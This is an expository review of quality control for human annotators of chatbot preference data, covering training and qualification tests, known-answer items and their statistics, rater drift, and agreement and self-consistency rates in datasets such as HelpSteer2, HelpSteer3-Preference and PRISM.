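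- Comparison used the same practice passages, but paired each one with a passage from the other source and asked which was machine-generated.

Clark and colleagues did not use the training to screen anyone out, and they applied the same rules for rejecting careless work to every group. Better results after training would therefore not come from selecting better people. But the untrained group took part first, so differences between batches of workers might explain some of the gap.

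| Training | Pay | Accuracy | "Definitely" answers | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 | 50% | 50% | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Instructions | $1.25 | 52% | 49% | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Examples | $1.75 | 55% | 65% | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Comparison | $2.25 | 53% | 53% | 0.06 to 0.08 |

Only the examples produced a statistically significant improvement overall, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Agreement, measured with a chance-corrected statistic similar to kappa, stayed close to zero throughout. People who had seen the examples gave "definitely" answers 65% of the time, up from 50%, although their accuracy rose by only five points. Judging the training by their confidence would therefore have overstated its benefit.

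The examples did change what people paid attention to. Clark and colleagues classified the reasons in 150 explanations from untrained people and 150 from people who had seen examples. The share of reasons about form, such as spelling and tone, fell from 47% to 33%, while the share about content rose from 25% to 50%. A developer would want this change in an annotator who chooses the friendlier answer about the moon, but in this experiment it barely helped people reach the right verdict.

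I would not read much pessimism about annotator training into these numbers.

The task may have limited how much training could help, if GPT-3's passages contained few reliable clues for people to find. By contrast, an annotator can catch a wrong dose in an answer about paracetamol by looking it up. The training was also very short. Clark and colleagues still recommend examples for small crowdsourced jobs, and suggest that longer training for qualified people may work better.

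To test directly how much training adds to selection for chatbot answers, researchers could recruit one pool of annotators, give a randomly chosen half the training course, admit everyone, and have both halves rate the same answers. The AlpacaFarm, HelpSteer3-Preference, deep-research and chart projects did not include this comparison, so their results cannot show how much training adds.

### Whose standard annotators learn

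If researchers write the practice labels, annotators may learn the researchers' taste. This is a particular problem for AlpacaFarm, which told annotators to decide by their own preference but admitted the applicants whose preferences on a 25-pair test were closest to those of five students. If any of the pairs depended on taste, an applicant could follow the guidelines and still lose a point for preferring the response the students had not chosen.

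Dubois and colleagues have a partial defense. Their test used pairs that most of the authors agreed on, so it may mainly catch people who don't read the responses. One worked example in their guidelines asks for a paraphrase of "What is the capital of France?", and one of the responses answers the question instead. Rejecting applicants who get that wrong hardly imposes anybody's taste. The strength of this defense depends on how many of the 25 pairs were as clear as this one.

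Lv and colleagues say that calibration is meant to align how annotators interpret the four criteria (whether a report meets the need behind the question, usefulness, completeness and coherence), not to enforce one correct taste. They also left the criteria's weights open so that they could learn from the data how people trade them off. When the criteria conflicted, however, annotators were to prioritize them in the order listed above.

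The pass mark doesn't fit this aim very well. Applicants had to match the authors' overall choices, so someone who understood every criterion but weighed them differently could fail. The conversation with the lead annotator could reveal this difference, but applicants still had to meet the 80% mark to join. A test that asked about each criterion separately would measure shared interpretation more directly.

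For some tasks, though, the whole purpose of training is to teach the developer's standard. A company that wants dangerous dosage errors to count heavily against an answer needs annotators who apply that rule, whatever their own preferences. This is the prescriptive approach from the previous section. A developer that publishes its instructions should also publish the practice items and the reasons for their labels, since annotators learn the standard partly from them.

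A project that mixes prescriptive and descriptive criteria can test applicants differently on each. It could require them to match its labels on drug doses, but check only that they read both birthday poems and can give a reason for preferring one.

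## Known-answer tasks and quality checks during the work

An annotator who passes a qualification test may start skimming months later. To detect this, developers mix known-answer tasks into the ordinary work. These are items whose correct rating was set in advance, and they are also called golden questions, gold items or benchmark tasks.

Suppose an annotator gets 200 comparisons in a week, and 20 of them are known-answer items. The developer checks those 20 choices against the fixed answers and uses the score to estimate how good the other 180 choices are. If the score is low, the developer might retrain the annotator, withhold a bonus or end the contract. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which proposes a way to collect preferences from ordinary chatbot users, lists retraining and filtering out poor data as common responses.

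Filtering works better if the developer spreads the known-answer items evenly through the queue. If most of the mistakes fall on Thursday and Friday, the developer can discard the work from those two days and keep the rest, although four items a day show only roughly when the trouble started.

### Hidden and open items

Hidden items are used to monitor annotators, who never learn that the answer was fixed. Open items teach annotators by showing them the expected rating, with an explanation, after they submit their own. They work like the practice rounds in the previous section, except that they appear during live work.

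A known-answer item can't be used for long to both test annotators and teach them. Once annotators have seen the explanation, they know the answer and may pass it on to colleagues, so a correct rating later proves little. But if the developer never explains a failed hidden item, the annotator will probably repeat the mistake in live work. One solution is to keep a hidden pool for testing and an open pool for teaching, and move items from the first to the second after a few weeks of use.

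### How much 20 items can reveal

A score on 20 hidden items is as noisy as a score on the 20-pair qualification test in the previous section. With the same pass mark of 16, an annotator whose long-run accuracy is 85% passes about 83% of the time. The table also shows shorter and longer tests with the same 80% pass mark.

| Items | Pass mark | Passes if right 70% of the time | Passes if right 80% of the time | Passes if right 85% of the time |
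|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 38% | 68% | 82% |
| 20 | 16 | 24% | 63% | 83% |
| 50 | 40 | 8% | 58% | 88% |
| 100 | 80 | 2% | 56% | 93% |

Adding items mainly helps to catch the weaker annotator. Someone whose true accuracy is exactly 80%, the pass mark, has close to a 50% chance of passing however many items there are.

Frequent testing can also remove good annotators by chance. If the developer dismisses anyone who fails one weekly 20-item test, about 53% of annotators who are 85% accurate will be gone after four weeks. If the developer instead combines the four weeks' scores and requires 64 correct answers out of 80, about 92% of these annotators pass, along with only about 3% of those who are 70% accurate. However, a poor annotator then works for a month before the developer acts.

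Known-answer items also cost money. If one item in ten has a known answer, a developer who pays for 1,000 ratings gets 100 test results and 900 new labels.

### Choosing items

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good known-answer question has an answer that is certain and looks like the rest of the work. In one version of their model, the annotator reads a comparison carefully with some probability and otherwise picks a response at random.

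This model makes it easy to calculate how poorly contested items work. The table compares a fully attentive annotator with one who pays attention 80% of the time. The last column gives roughly how many items a developer needs to tell the two annotators apart with at most a 10% chance of misjudging either.

| Careful people who choose the "correct" answer | Score if always attentive | Score if attentive 80% of the time | Items needed |
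|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 22 |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 120 |
| 60% | 60% | 58% | 4,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

Contested items are also unfair as known-answer tasks. Liu, Cai and colleagues give an example from NVIDIA's original HelpSteer data in which a user asks about the history of the bed. Both answers start with simple ancient platforms and end with adjustable modern beds. If a developer declared one of them correct, careful annotators would lose points for a reasonable choice, and those who wanted to keep their jobs would start guessing what the developer likes. Their labels would then reflect those guesses instead of their own preferences, which the project set out to learn.

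Known-answer items, also called golden questions, should look like ordinary work because annotators who can recognize them can try hard only on those. Liu, Cai and colleagues tested this with 90 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each person chose the safer of two responses in nine comparisons, two of which were golden questions, and earned a bonus of half the base pay for getting both of those right. The golden questions looked like the others for 45 people, while for the other 45 the same two prompts ended with an instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys.

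| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven items, both golden questions right | Accuracy on the other seven items, at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like ordinary work | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good annotators from poor ones somewhat better. But the four-point difference between the gaps could easily be chance, because there were so few people and only seven other items each. Those seven items also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether golden questions can identify people with good judgment on difficult comparisons.

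Annotators can recognize even a well-disguised known-answer item if they see it often enough. These items usually go to many people, while an ordinary item goes to one or a few, so annotators who compare their items can identify the known-answer ones by looking for overlap. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using a few tens of known-answer items, or up to a hundred, partly because a small set is vulnerable to this kind of attack.

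Writing that many items by hand is slow, so they propose using an existing reward model to find candidates. The developer computes the model's win probability for every pair, keeps the pairs where it is furthest from 50%, and asks experts to remove any bad ones. On most of the six preference data sets they tried, the reward model's choice matched the recorded preference on more than 90% of its most certain pairs.

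This method has two weaknesses. The pairs on which a reward model is most confident are usually easy, so they only test whether annotators are paying attention. A careful annotator who knows nothing about medicine could score 100% on them and still choose the wrong answer about drug doses. The reward model may also be confident and wrong, which is why the experts' check is essential. If the model was trained on the choices of people who preferred the friendly but false answer about the moon, that pair could become a golden question with the false answer marked correct, and the developer would then penalize the annotators who knew better.

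The best items for testing judgment have answers that are certain but not obvious. A developer can make them by taking a correct answer and changing one checkable fact, as in the ibuprofen example. A pharmacist would be certain which version is better, but someone skimming would miss the difference.

### Checking annotators against experts or themselves

Known-answer tasks don't work for comparisons where no answer is certain, so a developer needs another kind of check. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares having an expert re-rate a sample of an annotator's work with having the annotator unknowingly rate some items twice.

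On three of the four preference data sets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, experts would need to check about 100 to 500 items per annotator to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the checker knows what share of people would prefer each answer. The fourth data set had clearer preferences and needed far fewer checks. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to re-rate several hundred of them. At that point the company might as well pay experts to do the annotation, though their work would also need checking.

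The formulas show why. Let η be the share of items to which the annotator pays attention. Then:

chance of agreeing with the expert = 1/2 + c × η/2

chance of agreeing with oneself = 1/2 + (1 - δ) × η/2

The constant c measures how strongly the expert and attentive annotators lean towards the same answers. For a single pair, it is 4 × (p - 1/2) × (q - 1/2), where p is the chance that an attentive annotator chooses the first answer and q is the chance that the expert does. The other constant, δ, is twice the probability that an attentive annotator gives a different verdict the second time.

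Suppose p and q are both 70%, so c is 0.16, and δ is 0.1. A fully attentive annotator agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who is attentive 80% of the time agrees 56.4% of the time. These two rates are almost impossible to tell apart. The gap is wider in how often each annotator agrees with themselves, which is 95% for the first and 86% for the second.

This advantage depends on why the preference is only 70%. If 70% of people firmly prefer the first answer and the rest firmly prefer the second, each person will choose the same way twice, and repeats will work well. If everyone finds the pair difficult and wavers, attentive people will contradict themselves too. The model largely leaves out this second possibility because it uses a single δ for close and clear pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues support their argument with theory and with simulations based on real preference data,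 but do not test it on working annotators.

The model also assumes that inattentive people choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer would give the same answer on every repeat and look like a perfect annotator. Repeats can therefore supplement known-answer items but can't replace them.

### Paying for accuracy

Both papers also analyze how pay should depend on the test results. In their models, the annotator weighs pay against effort, and the company sees only those results. Under a pass-or-fail scheme, the annotator gets base pay plus a bonus for reaching the pass mark. Under a linear scheme, pay rises with every correct or consistent item.

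A pass-or-fail bonus gives annotators a reason to aim just above the pass mark. As the number of test items grows, their scores become more predictable, so they can safely aim closer to the mark. Pay that rises linearly with score rewards improvement at any level.

Liu, Wang and colleagues compare each scheme with an ideal in which the company can observe effort directly. As the number of test items n grows, the company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n under linear pay, but only to 1/√(n log n) under a bonus. Going from 25 items to 100 cuts the loss to about 25% of its earlier size with linear pay and about 42% with a bonus. These rates apply to large numbers of items and do not determine which scheme has the smaller loss to begin with.

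The result depends on annotators being able to adjust their effort gradually. If they could only choose between a few fixed levels, such as careful and careless, a bonus would close the gap exponentially fast. According to Liu, Cai and colleagues, a bonus also has the advantage that its pass mark lets the company control roughly how much effort it gets, while linear pay offers no such guarantee. Their Prolific experiment gave everybody the same bonus, so it can't settle whether a bonus is better than linear pay.

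Developers who pay evaluators for consistency should be especially careful. If pay rises linearly with consistency on repeated items, the easiest way to earn the full amount is to choose the longer answer every time.

### Drift

Drift is a change over time in the standard an annotator applies. Fatigue can make annotators careless, practice can make them more skilled or more severe, and revised instructions can change the standard on purpose.

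Revisions to the instructions also affect the known-answer items. If new instructions take points off for emojis, somebody has to relabel every item that contains them that same day. Otherwise, annotators who follow the new rules will fail those items. The relabelled items are then a good way to find people who missed the update.

Fatigue can appear within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined data from people who sorted small pictures into ten categories. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 people's accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures, then deteriorated sharply, and got only six of ten attention checks right. Another got eight right and passed, even though their accuracy declined in the second half. Attention checks can miss a gradual change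 like this, especially if the developer looks only at the total.

Developers can also look for fatigue without known answers. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured runs of identical labels from three annotators who labelled the sentiment of texts. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. For two of the three, long runs became more common in the same late batches where agreement fell most steeply. This may indicate fatigue, but runs also get longer when more of the texts really do have the same sentiment, so developers should check the texts before concluding that an annotator was inattentive.

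Drift is harder to notice when all annotators shift in the same direction, because they continue to agree with each other. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) detected such a shift by asking people to rate the same human-written research idea in two waves. After the researchers adjusted their AI system to match the first wave's ratings, AI-generated ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second wave, but the unchanged human idea rose by 0.44 points. Once the researchers subtracted each person's change on that idea, the apparent improvement in the AI-generated ideas disappeared.

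A developer comparing this month's model with last month's could mistake a change in the raters' standards for a change in the model. Including a few unchanged answers in both rounds would reveal the mistake. Repeats work best alongside a record of how often people use each label. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of contrasting phrases in research papers, one annotator kept the same label on 61 of 80 hidden repeats and the other on 67. The second annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none from "annoying" to something else, which is too few changes to show a trend. Yet that person's rate of "annoying" labels on one group of papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches labelled on different days.

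In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that annotators under sustained stress from their work, such as reading about abuse and self-harm, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. Averaging labels won't remove this drift if it affects many annotators at once. Suppose 20% of labels come from annotators in this state, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. A pair that would have split 50-50 then splits 53-47, however many labels the developer collects. That split corresponds to a score gap of about 0.12 in the reward model.

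These numbers are illustrative. The paper presents a hypothesis and an audit plan but does not measure drift. Most of the evidence of strain it cites comes from content moderation, and little comes from people who compare chatbot answers. The audit would use timestamps, session lengths and the recent share of sensitive prompts as proxies for an annotator's state, then check whether preferences change with them. It would also look for sudden changes around revisions to the instructions. Preferences that stay stable after accounting for the topic, the model version and the instructions would count against the hypothesis.

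Of the paper's five predictions, only one directly concerns how annotators' preferences change with exposure, and testing it requires companies' private records. The other four concern what the finished models write. A model's warmth on distressing topics could come from tired annotators or equally from a company that wanted a warm model, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge. Companies that already log timestamps and annotator IDs could run the more direct test.

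### AI use and deliberate misrating

Some annotators have a language model do their work. In September 2026, Cox reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this. One who admitted it shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another said that people use AI "all the time" and are regularly let go for it. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

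Known-answer items are a poor defense against annotators who use language models to do their work, because a good model would probably pass most of them, particularly if a reward model chose the pairs. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, the contractors who review other people's work must look for an overall pattern of signs, including repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and very fast completion. Reviewers may not use AI detectors, which the document calls unreliable, and may not tell annotators what made them suspicious. This secrecy makes cheating harder to disguise, but it also makes it harder for annotators to defend themselves against false accusations. Nobody has published how often the reviewers are wrong.

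Cox also spoke to a contractor who had trained models for various unnamed AI companies. The contractor said they either chose answers at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

All of this is anonymous testimony, partly supported by documents. It shows that companies worry about AI use and that at least a few people say they have cheated or sabotaged their work, but it doesn't show how common cheating or sabotage is.

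An annotator who chose at random on every item would almost certainly fail a 20-item test. One who is normally right 90% of the time but deliberately reverses one choice in ten would be much harder to catch, because they would still be right 82% of the time and would pass the test about 72% of the time.

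## How often annotators agree with each other and with themselves

Developers set the correct verdicts for known-answer items in advance and compare annotators' verdicts with them. Most items have no fixed answer, so developers check how often two annotators give the same verdict, and occasionally whether one annotator gives the same verdict twice.

When annotators choose the better of two answers, they typically agree on 60% to 75% of pairs, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Some projects report much higher agreement, but usually after removing the items on which annotators disagreed most.

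### Agreement on which answer is better

The best-known agreement rate is probably the figure of about 73% that OpenAI reported for its InstructGPT annotators. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported about 63% for Anthropic's data and called that poor. But OpenAI compared annotators with each other, while Anthropic compared crowdworkers with its own researchers, so some of the gap may come from a difference in outlook between researchers and crowdworkers.

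Anthropic picked crowdworkers who had varied and sophisticated conversations with the model, guessing that they would also be good judges, and measured agreement only afterwards. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the company hoped that a large and diverse set of judgments would be about as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked set.

If each answer wins half the time, 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46, and 63% to a kappa of 0.26.

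The agreement rate doesn't show why annotators disagree. Two annotators will agree on 73% of pairs if each picks the better answer 84% of the time and they make their mistakes independently. They will also agree on 73% if 46% of the pairs have an obvious winner and everybody guesses on the rest. Asking more people about each pair will nearly always identify the better answer in the first case, but in the second it wastes money on more than half the data.

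OpenAI also asked people who had produced no training data to compare its models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that they preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original annotators did. This is good evidence that the two groups agreed about which model was better, but they could still have disagreed about many individual answers, because those disagreements largely cancel out in an overall win rate.

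Stricter screening has not pushed agreement much higher. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, researchers gave a qualification test to 50 native English speakers with degrees and hired 16 who judged at least nine out of ten pairs correctly. In the main task, four people compared each pair of answers, and agreement ranged from about 60% to 74% depending on the type of request. Every qualification pair had a clear winner, so the test didn't measure judgment on close pairs.

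Annotators may agree more when asked a narrower question. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety. When crowdworkers gave a single overall preference instead, they agreed 62% of the time. This is what one would expect if people weigh the two criteria differently.

### Agreement on five criteria in HelpSteer2

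NVIDIA reported annotator agreement for HelpSteer2 at three stages, which few developers do. At least three people scored each answer, and two more scored it if the first three were more than two points apart on helpfulness. About 1,000 people shared the work, so any two of them rarely rated the same answers. The quadratic-weighted kappas that Wang and colleagues report therefore describe the workforce as a whole.

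| Criterion | At first | After improvements | After final filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Several changes could explain the jump from the first column to the second. NVIDIA clarified its instructions during this period, but it also kept only the three ratings that agreed most out of up to five, which raises kappa even if no annotator judges any differently. Its vendor had at least two people review every annotation, and discarded the work of annotators it distrusted or who often disagreed with others. By the end of the project, NVIDIA and the vendor had excluded about half of all annotations.

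The table hints that the selection mattered a lot. The two clarifications that Wang and colleagues describe concerned coherence and helpfulness, yet the kappa for correctness rose just as much (by 0.243, against 0.241 for helpfulness and 0.218 for coherence). They mention these two only as examples, so others may have concerned correctness.

The last column is easier to interpret because nobody rated anything again. Wang and colleagues removed the roughly 10% of samples on which annotators still differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and 0.078 for correctness, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness and correctness scores are strongly correlated in this data (0.94), so filtering out disagreements about one also removes disagreements about the other. The filter barely affected verbosity, which has almost no relation to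 helpfulness.

To learn what clearer instructions achieve, a developer could have two similar groups of annotators rate the same batch, one under the old wording and one under the new, then count every rating from both groups.

Coherence has the lowest kappa at the start and nearly the lowest at the end. This is more likely because nearly all the answers were coherent than because annotators couldn't agree on what the word meant. The average score was 3.64 out of 4, and the scores were only about half as spread out as those for helpfulness. When almost every score is a 3 or a 4, even small disagreements lower kappa.

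A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that, after filtering, two annotators typically differed by a little less than one point on coherence and about the same on helpfulness. But the responses differed less in coherence, so much of the variation in the coherence scores that a reward model learns from is noise.

### Specialists and two vendors in HelpSteer3-Preference

HelpSteer3-Preference has some of the highest agreement of any public preference data. The values below, from Wang and colleagues, cover only the data left after NVIDIA kept the three closest ratings for each pair and dropped pairs where those three were more than two points apart. The spread is the standard deviation of the final preferences on the scale from -3 to 3.

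| Type of prompt | Vendor | Extra requirement | Weighted kappa | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | None | 0.896 | 2.04 |
| Science and engineering | Scale AI | Relevant degree | 0.894 | 2.06 |
| Code | Scale AI | Work as a software engineer | 0.897 | 1.92 |
| Multilingual | Translated | Fluency in the language | 0.857 | 1.70 |

The specialists agreed with each other about as often as the generalists did, but their expertise may still have helped. They judged more technical answers, on which people without a degree or programming experience might have agreed much less, and the filtering had removed the worst disagreements from every group. The four graduate students who ranked chart reports for Gan and colleagues also had relevant training but agreed less, with an average correlation of roughly 0.35 to 0.53, although that is a different statistic on a different task.

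As with coherence, the multilingual kappa is lower mainly because the ratings vary less. Judging by the spreads in the table, two multilingual annotators typically differed no more than two annotators of general prompts did.

Section 2 gave two possible reasons why the multilingual ratings sit closer to the middle of the scale. The vendors may have trained people differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by April 2023. Wang and colleagues note that people may have kept their requests simple at that time, especially in languages other than English.

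The data contain some evidence against each explanation. The coding prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet their ratings cluster around "better", so an old source of prompts isn't enough to produce mild ratings. Ratings in NVIDIA's earlier HelpSteer2-Preference data cluster around no difference, like the multilingual ones. Scale AI supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2, and if the same workforce made the HelpSteer2-Preference comparisons, the vendor can't be the whole explanation either. Sending the same few hundred pairs to both vendors would settle the question fairly cheaply.

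### Scores and comparisons of the same answers

Developers often choose comparisons over scores because they expect people to agree more when they only have to pick a winner. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* by having the same people judge the same answers both ways.

The study used 720 prompts from Anthropic's 2022 data, half from the helpfulness conversations and half from the harmlessness ones, each with two answers. The annotators were 33 students on a graduate computer science course who had an hour of interactive training. They rated "quality", which the instructions deliberately left undefined. In one task, they scored single answers from 1 to 5. In the other, they compared the two answers to a prompt and said which was better, if either, and whether by a little or a lot. Two people judged each item, and they did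 the two tasks at different times with the items reshuffled.

| | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa, counting the size of the difference | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Weighted kappa, counting only which answer is better | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Same verdict on which is better | 54% | 59% |
| Same verdict, or at least one person saw no difference | 86% | 81% |

For the rows about which answer is better, Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred a preference from each person's two scores. Neither format has a clear advantage, because each does better on some measures and the differences are small for a study with two ratings per item.

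The bottom two rows show that much of the disagreement was mild. The annotators picked opposite answers in only 19% of the comparisons, and in another 22% one had a preference while the other saw no difference. If a developer doesn't allow ties, many annotators who see no difference will choose arbitrarily, and about half of those choices will look like outright disagreement.

The kappa of 0.48 for scores is also close to HelpSteer2's first value for helpfulness, 0.465, even though HelpSteer2's annotators had a written description of every score and these students had no definition. The comparison is loose because the answers and annotators were different, but it doesn't suggest that detailed descriptions produce high agreement by themselves.

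Dsouza and Kovatchev also checked each annotator's scores against that same person's comparisons. The two gave the same preference 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. On the full data, annotators agreed with themselves across formats slightly more than they agreed with others within one format. The paper describes self-agreement as the weaker of the two, but this is true only after removing the items on which two people strongly disagreed, which naturally raises the agreement between people.

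The study concludes that scores and comparisons may measure different things. This could be right, because someone who sees two answers side by side can notice an omission they would miss when reading either one alone. However, nobody in the study repeated the same task. If students who scored an answer twice would also have changed their minds 40% of the time, the change of format would have made no difference.

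Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the items annotators strongly disagreed on when scoring were mostly not the ones they strongly disagreed on when comparing. They called an item ambiguous if the two annotators were at least three points apart, which happened for about 10% of the scores and 13% of the comparisons. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. More overlap would be expected if some prompts were hard to judge in either format, and they take this to mean that ambiguity depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

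I think the result is weaker than it looks. Two sets of this size would overlap by about 0.11 to 0.15 by chance, so 0.25 is low but above chance. Two annotators are also too few to identify an ambiguous item reliably. Suppose the same 100 items are contested in both formats, and two people strongly disagree about a contested item half the time. About 50 items will show up as ambiguous in each format and about 25 in both, an overlap of only 0.5.

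High agreement is also possible without good judgment. When Dsouza and Kovatchev derived preferences from small language models, most pairs of models agreed with a weighted kappa above 0.8, well above the agreement among the students. Yet the models agreed with the students less than the students agreed with each other. Many of the pairs were a model and its fine-tuned version, so their similar preferences are unsurprising.

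### The same annotator asked again

Two annotators may disagree because they want different things from an answer, but that can't explain why one person gives the same answer two very different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such inconsistent scores in two public data sets.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people in many countries and 21 language models. Participants rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. Kirk and colleagues wanted people's own views, so they gave no guidelines on what made a reply good. They warn that using such a slider is demanding and adds some noise to each person's ratings.

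The other is *PluriHarms* (2026), in which Americans rated how harmful prompts were. They rated requests rather than a model's answers, so their ratings are less directly relevant to reward models.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. They measured similarity with software that compares the meaning of two texts and gives a score of up to 1. They required a score of at least 0.9 in PRISM but only 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice.

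| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar items | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median annotator | 56% | 37% |

The most striking cases are 44 pairs from PRISM in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. The scores within each pair differed by 15 to 90 points, averaging 35. One person said "Hello", got "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 at different times.

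Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by hand into four types:

- They classified 25 as non-attitudes, where the person had no real preference to report. The greeting is one. Another is a correct answer about geocaching that got both an 89 and a 15.
- They classified 14 as constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. Someone gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one could see as either balanced or evasive.
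- Four were measurement artifacts, such as a 47 and a 1 for a reply that merely repeated the user's question. The 47 suggests that the person hadn't read it.
- One was a real but unsettled view about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

They report that every inconsistency about a greeting or other generic exchange was a non-attitude, and treat this as evidence that the categories are meaningful. But they defined non-attitudes partly as responses to content that gives nobody a reason to have a preference, so greetings were almost certain to fall into that category. They acknowledge that sorting the inconsistencies took judgment and that other researchers might have classified borderline cases differently.

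Giving the same greeting different scores may also be less irrational than it looks. PRISM participants saw up to four replies to their opening message, so "Hi there!" could deserve a higher score beside three dull replies than beside three charming ones. The whole task took an average of 70 minutes, so the ratings were probably minutes apart. From the second turn onwards, participants rated two replies from the same model, and some pairs of identical replies may have appeared together.

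### How often people contradict themselves

The 44 cases show that people sometimes contradict themselves badly, but not how often. Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because the scores were far apart, and don't report how many identical pairs got similar scores. People would have been inconsistent on most of the identical pairs if there were 60 in total, but on only about 7% if there were 600.

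The 20% figure for PRISM doesn't reliably measure how often annotators disagree with themselves, because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, the person had rated two different replies to much the same prompt, and one may have been better.

An appendix to the paper gives very different figures for PRISM. With the same similarity threshold of 0.9 and the same 15-point cut-off, it reports 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 55% of them are inconsistent instead of 20%. The appendix presents this as a robustness check, because the rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the threshold is 0.6 or 1.

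That stability is a reason for doubt. If the pairs measured self-contradiction, people should be more consistent about identical prompts than about loosely related ones. Most of these pairs are likely different models' replies to the same opening message. Pairing those replies within each of the 8,011 conversations would produce roughly 42,000 pairs, close to the appendix's total. If the pairs are different replies, the 55% mostly shows that people scored them differently, as Kirk and colleagues had asked them to. The 56% for the median annotator probably comes from the same larger pool, since it is so far from 20%.

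The rate also depends on the cut-off. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores. When they required a gap of two standard deviations, calculated separately for each person, the rate fell from 54% to 21% in their broadest pool of PRISM pairs and from 37% to 15% in PluriHarms.

The PluriHarms figure of 36% has a separate problem. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, which about 100 people rated. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words. In the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful, for example because it asked for more of a pupil's personal details. Careful annotators should give the two prompts in such a pair different scores.

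People rated the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher in 106 cases, going by the definitions in the appendix. These cases are all included in the 36% counted as inconsistent, and they make up 44% of the 240 inconsistent pairs.

The three reworded pairs provide better evidence. People's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of those cases. The figure rises to 23% without the pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, which hardly anybody finds harmful in any wording. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to one wording of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

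Even here, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The second reactor prompt is about maximizing power output, which an annotator who knows little about reactors could mistake for an ordinary engineering goal. That annotator would be wrong about the danger but not necessarily inconsistent.

### Whether inconsistent annotators change the result

Ghafouri and colleagues report that for 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. If so, a safety model could learn a different standard depending on which annotators' labels a developer keeps.

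This analysis defines inconsistency differently. It groups prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measures how much each person's scores vary within a theme compared with random sets of prompts. No one rates anything twice. Suppose a theme has two mild prompts and two severe ones. Someone who scores them 80, 85, 95 and 100 will generally look more consistent than someone who scores them 10, 20, 90 and 95, although the second person may be drawing a sharper distinction. The comparison with random sets corrects for people who use the whole scale everywhere, but it can't separate inconsistent scoring from careful distinctions within a theme.

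The analysis also removes half the annotators rather than only a few unreliable ones. Ghafouri and colleagues split annotators at the median for consistency, repeatedly drew groups of five and took each group's majority verdict. The verdict flipped on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half instead of from everyone, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

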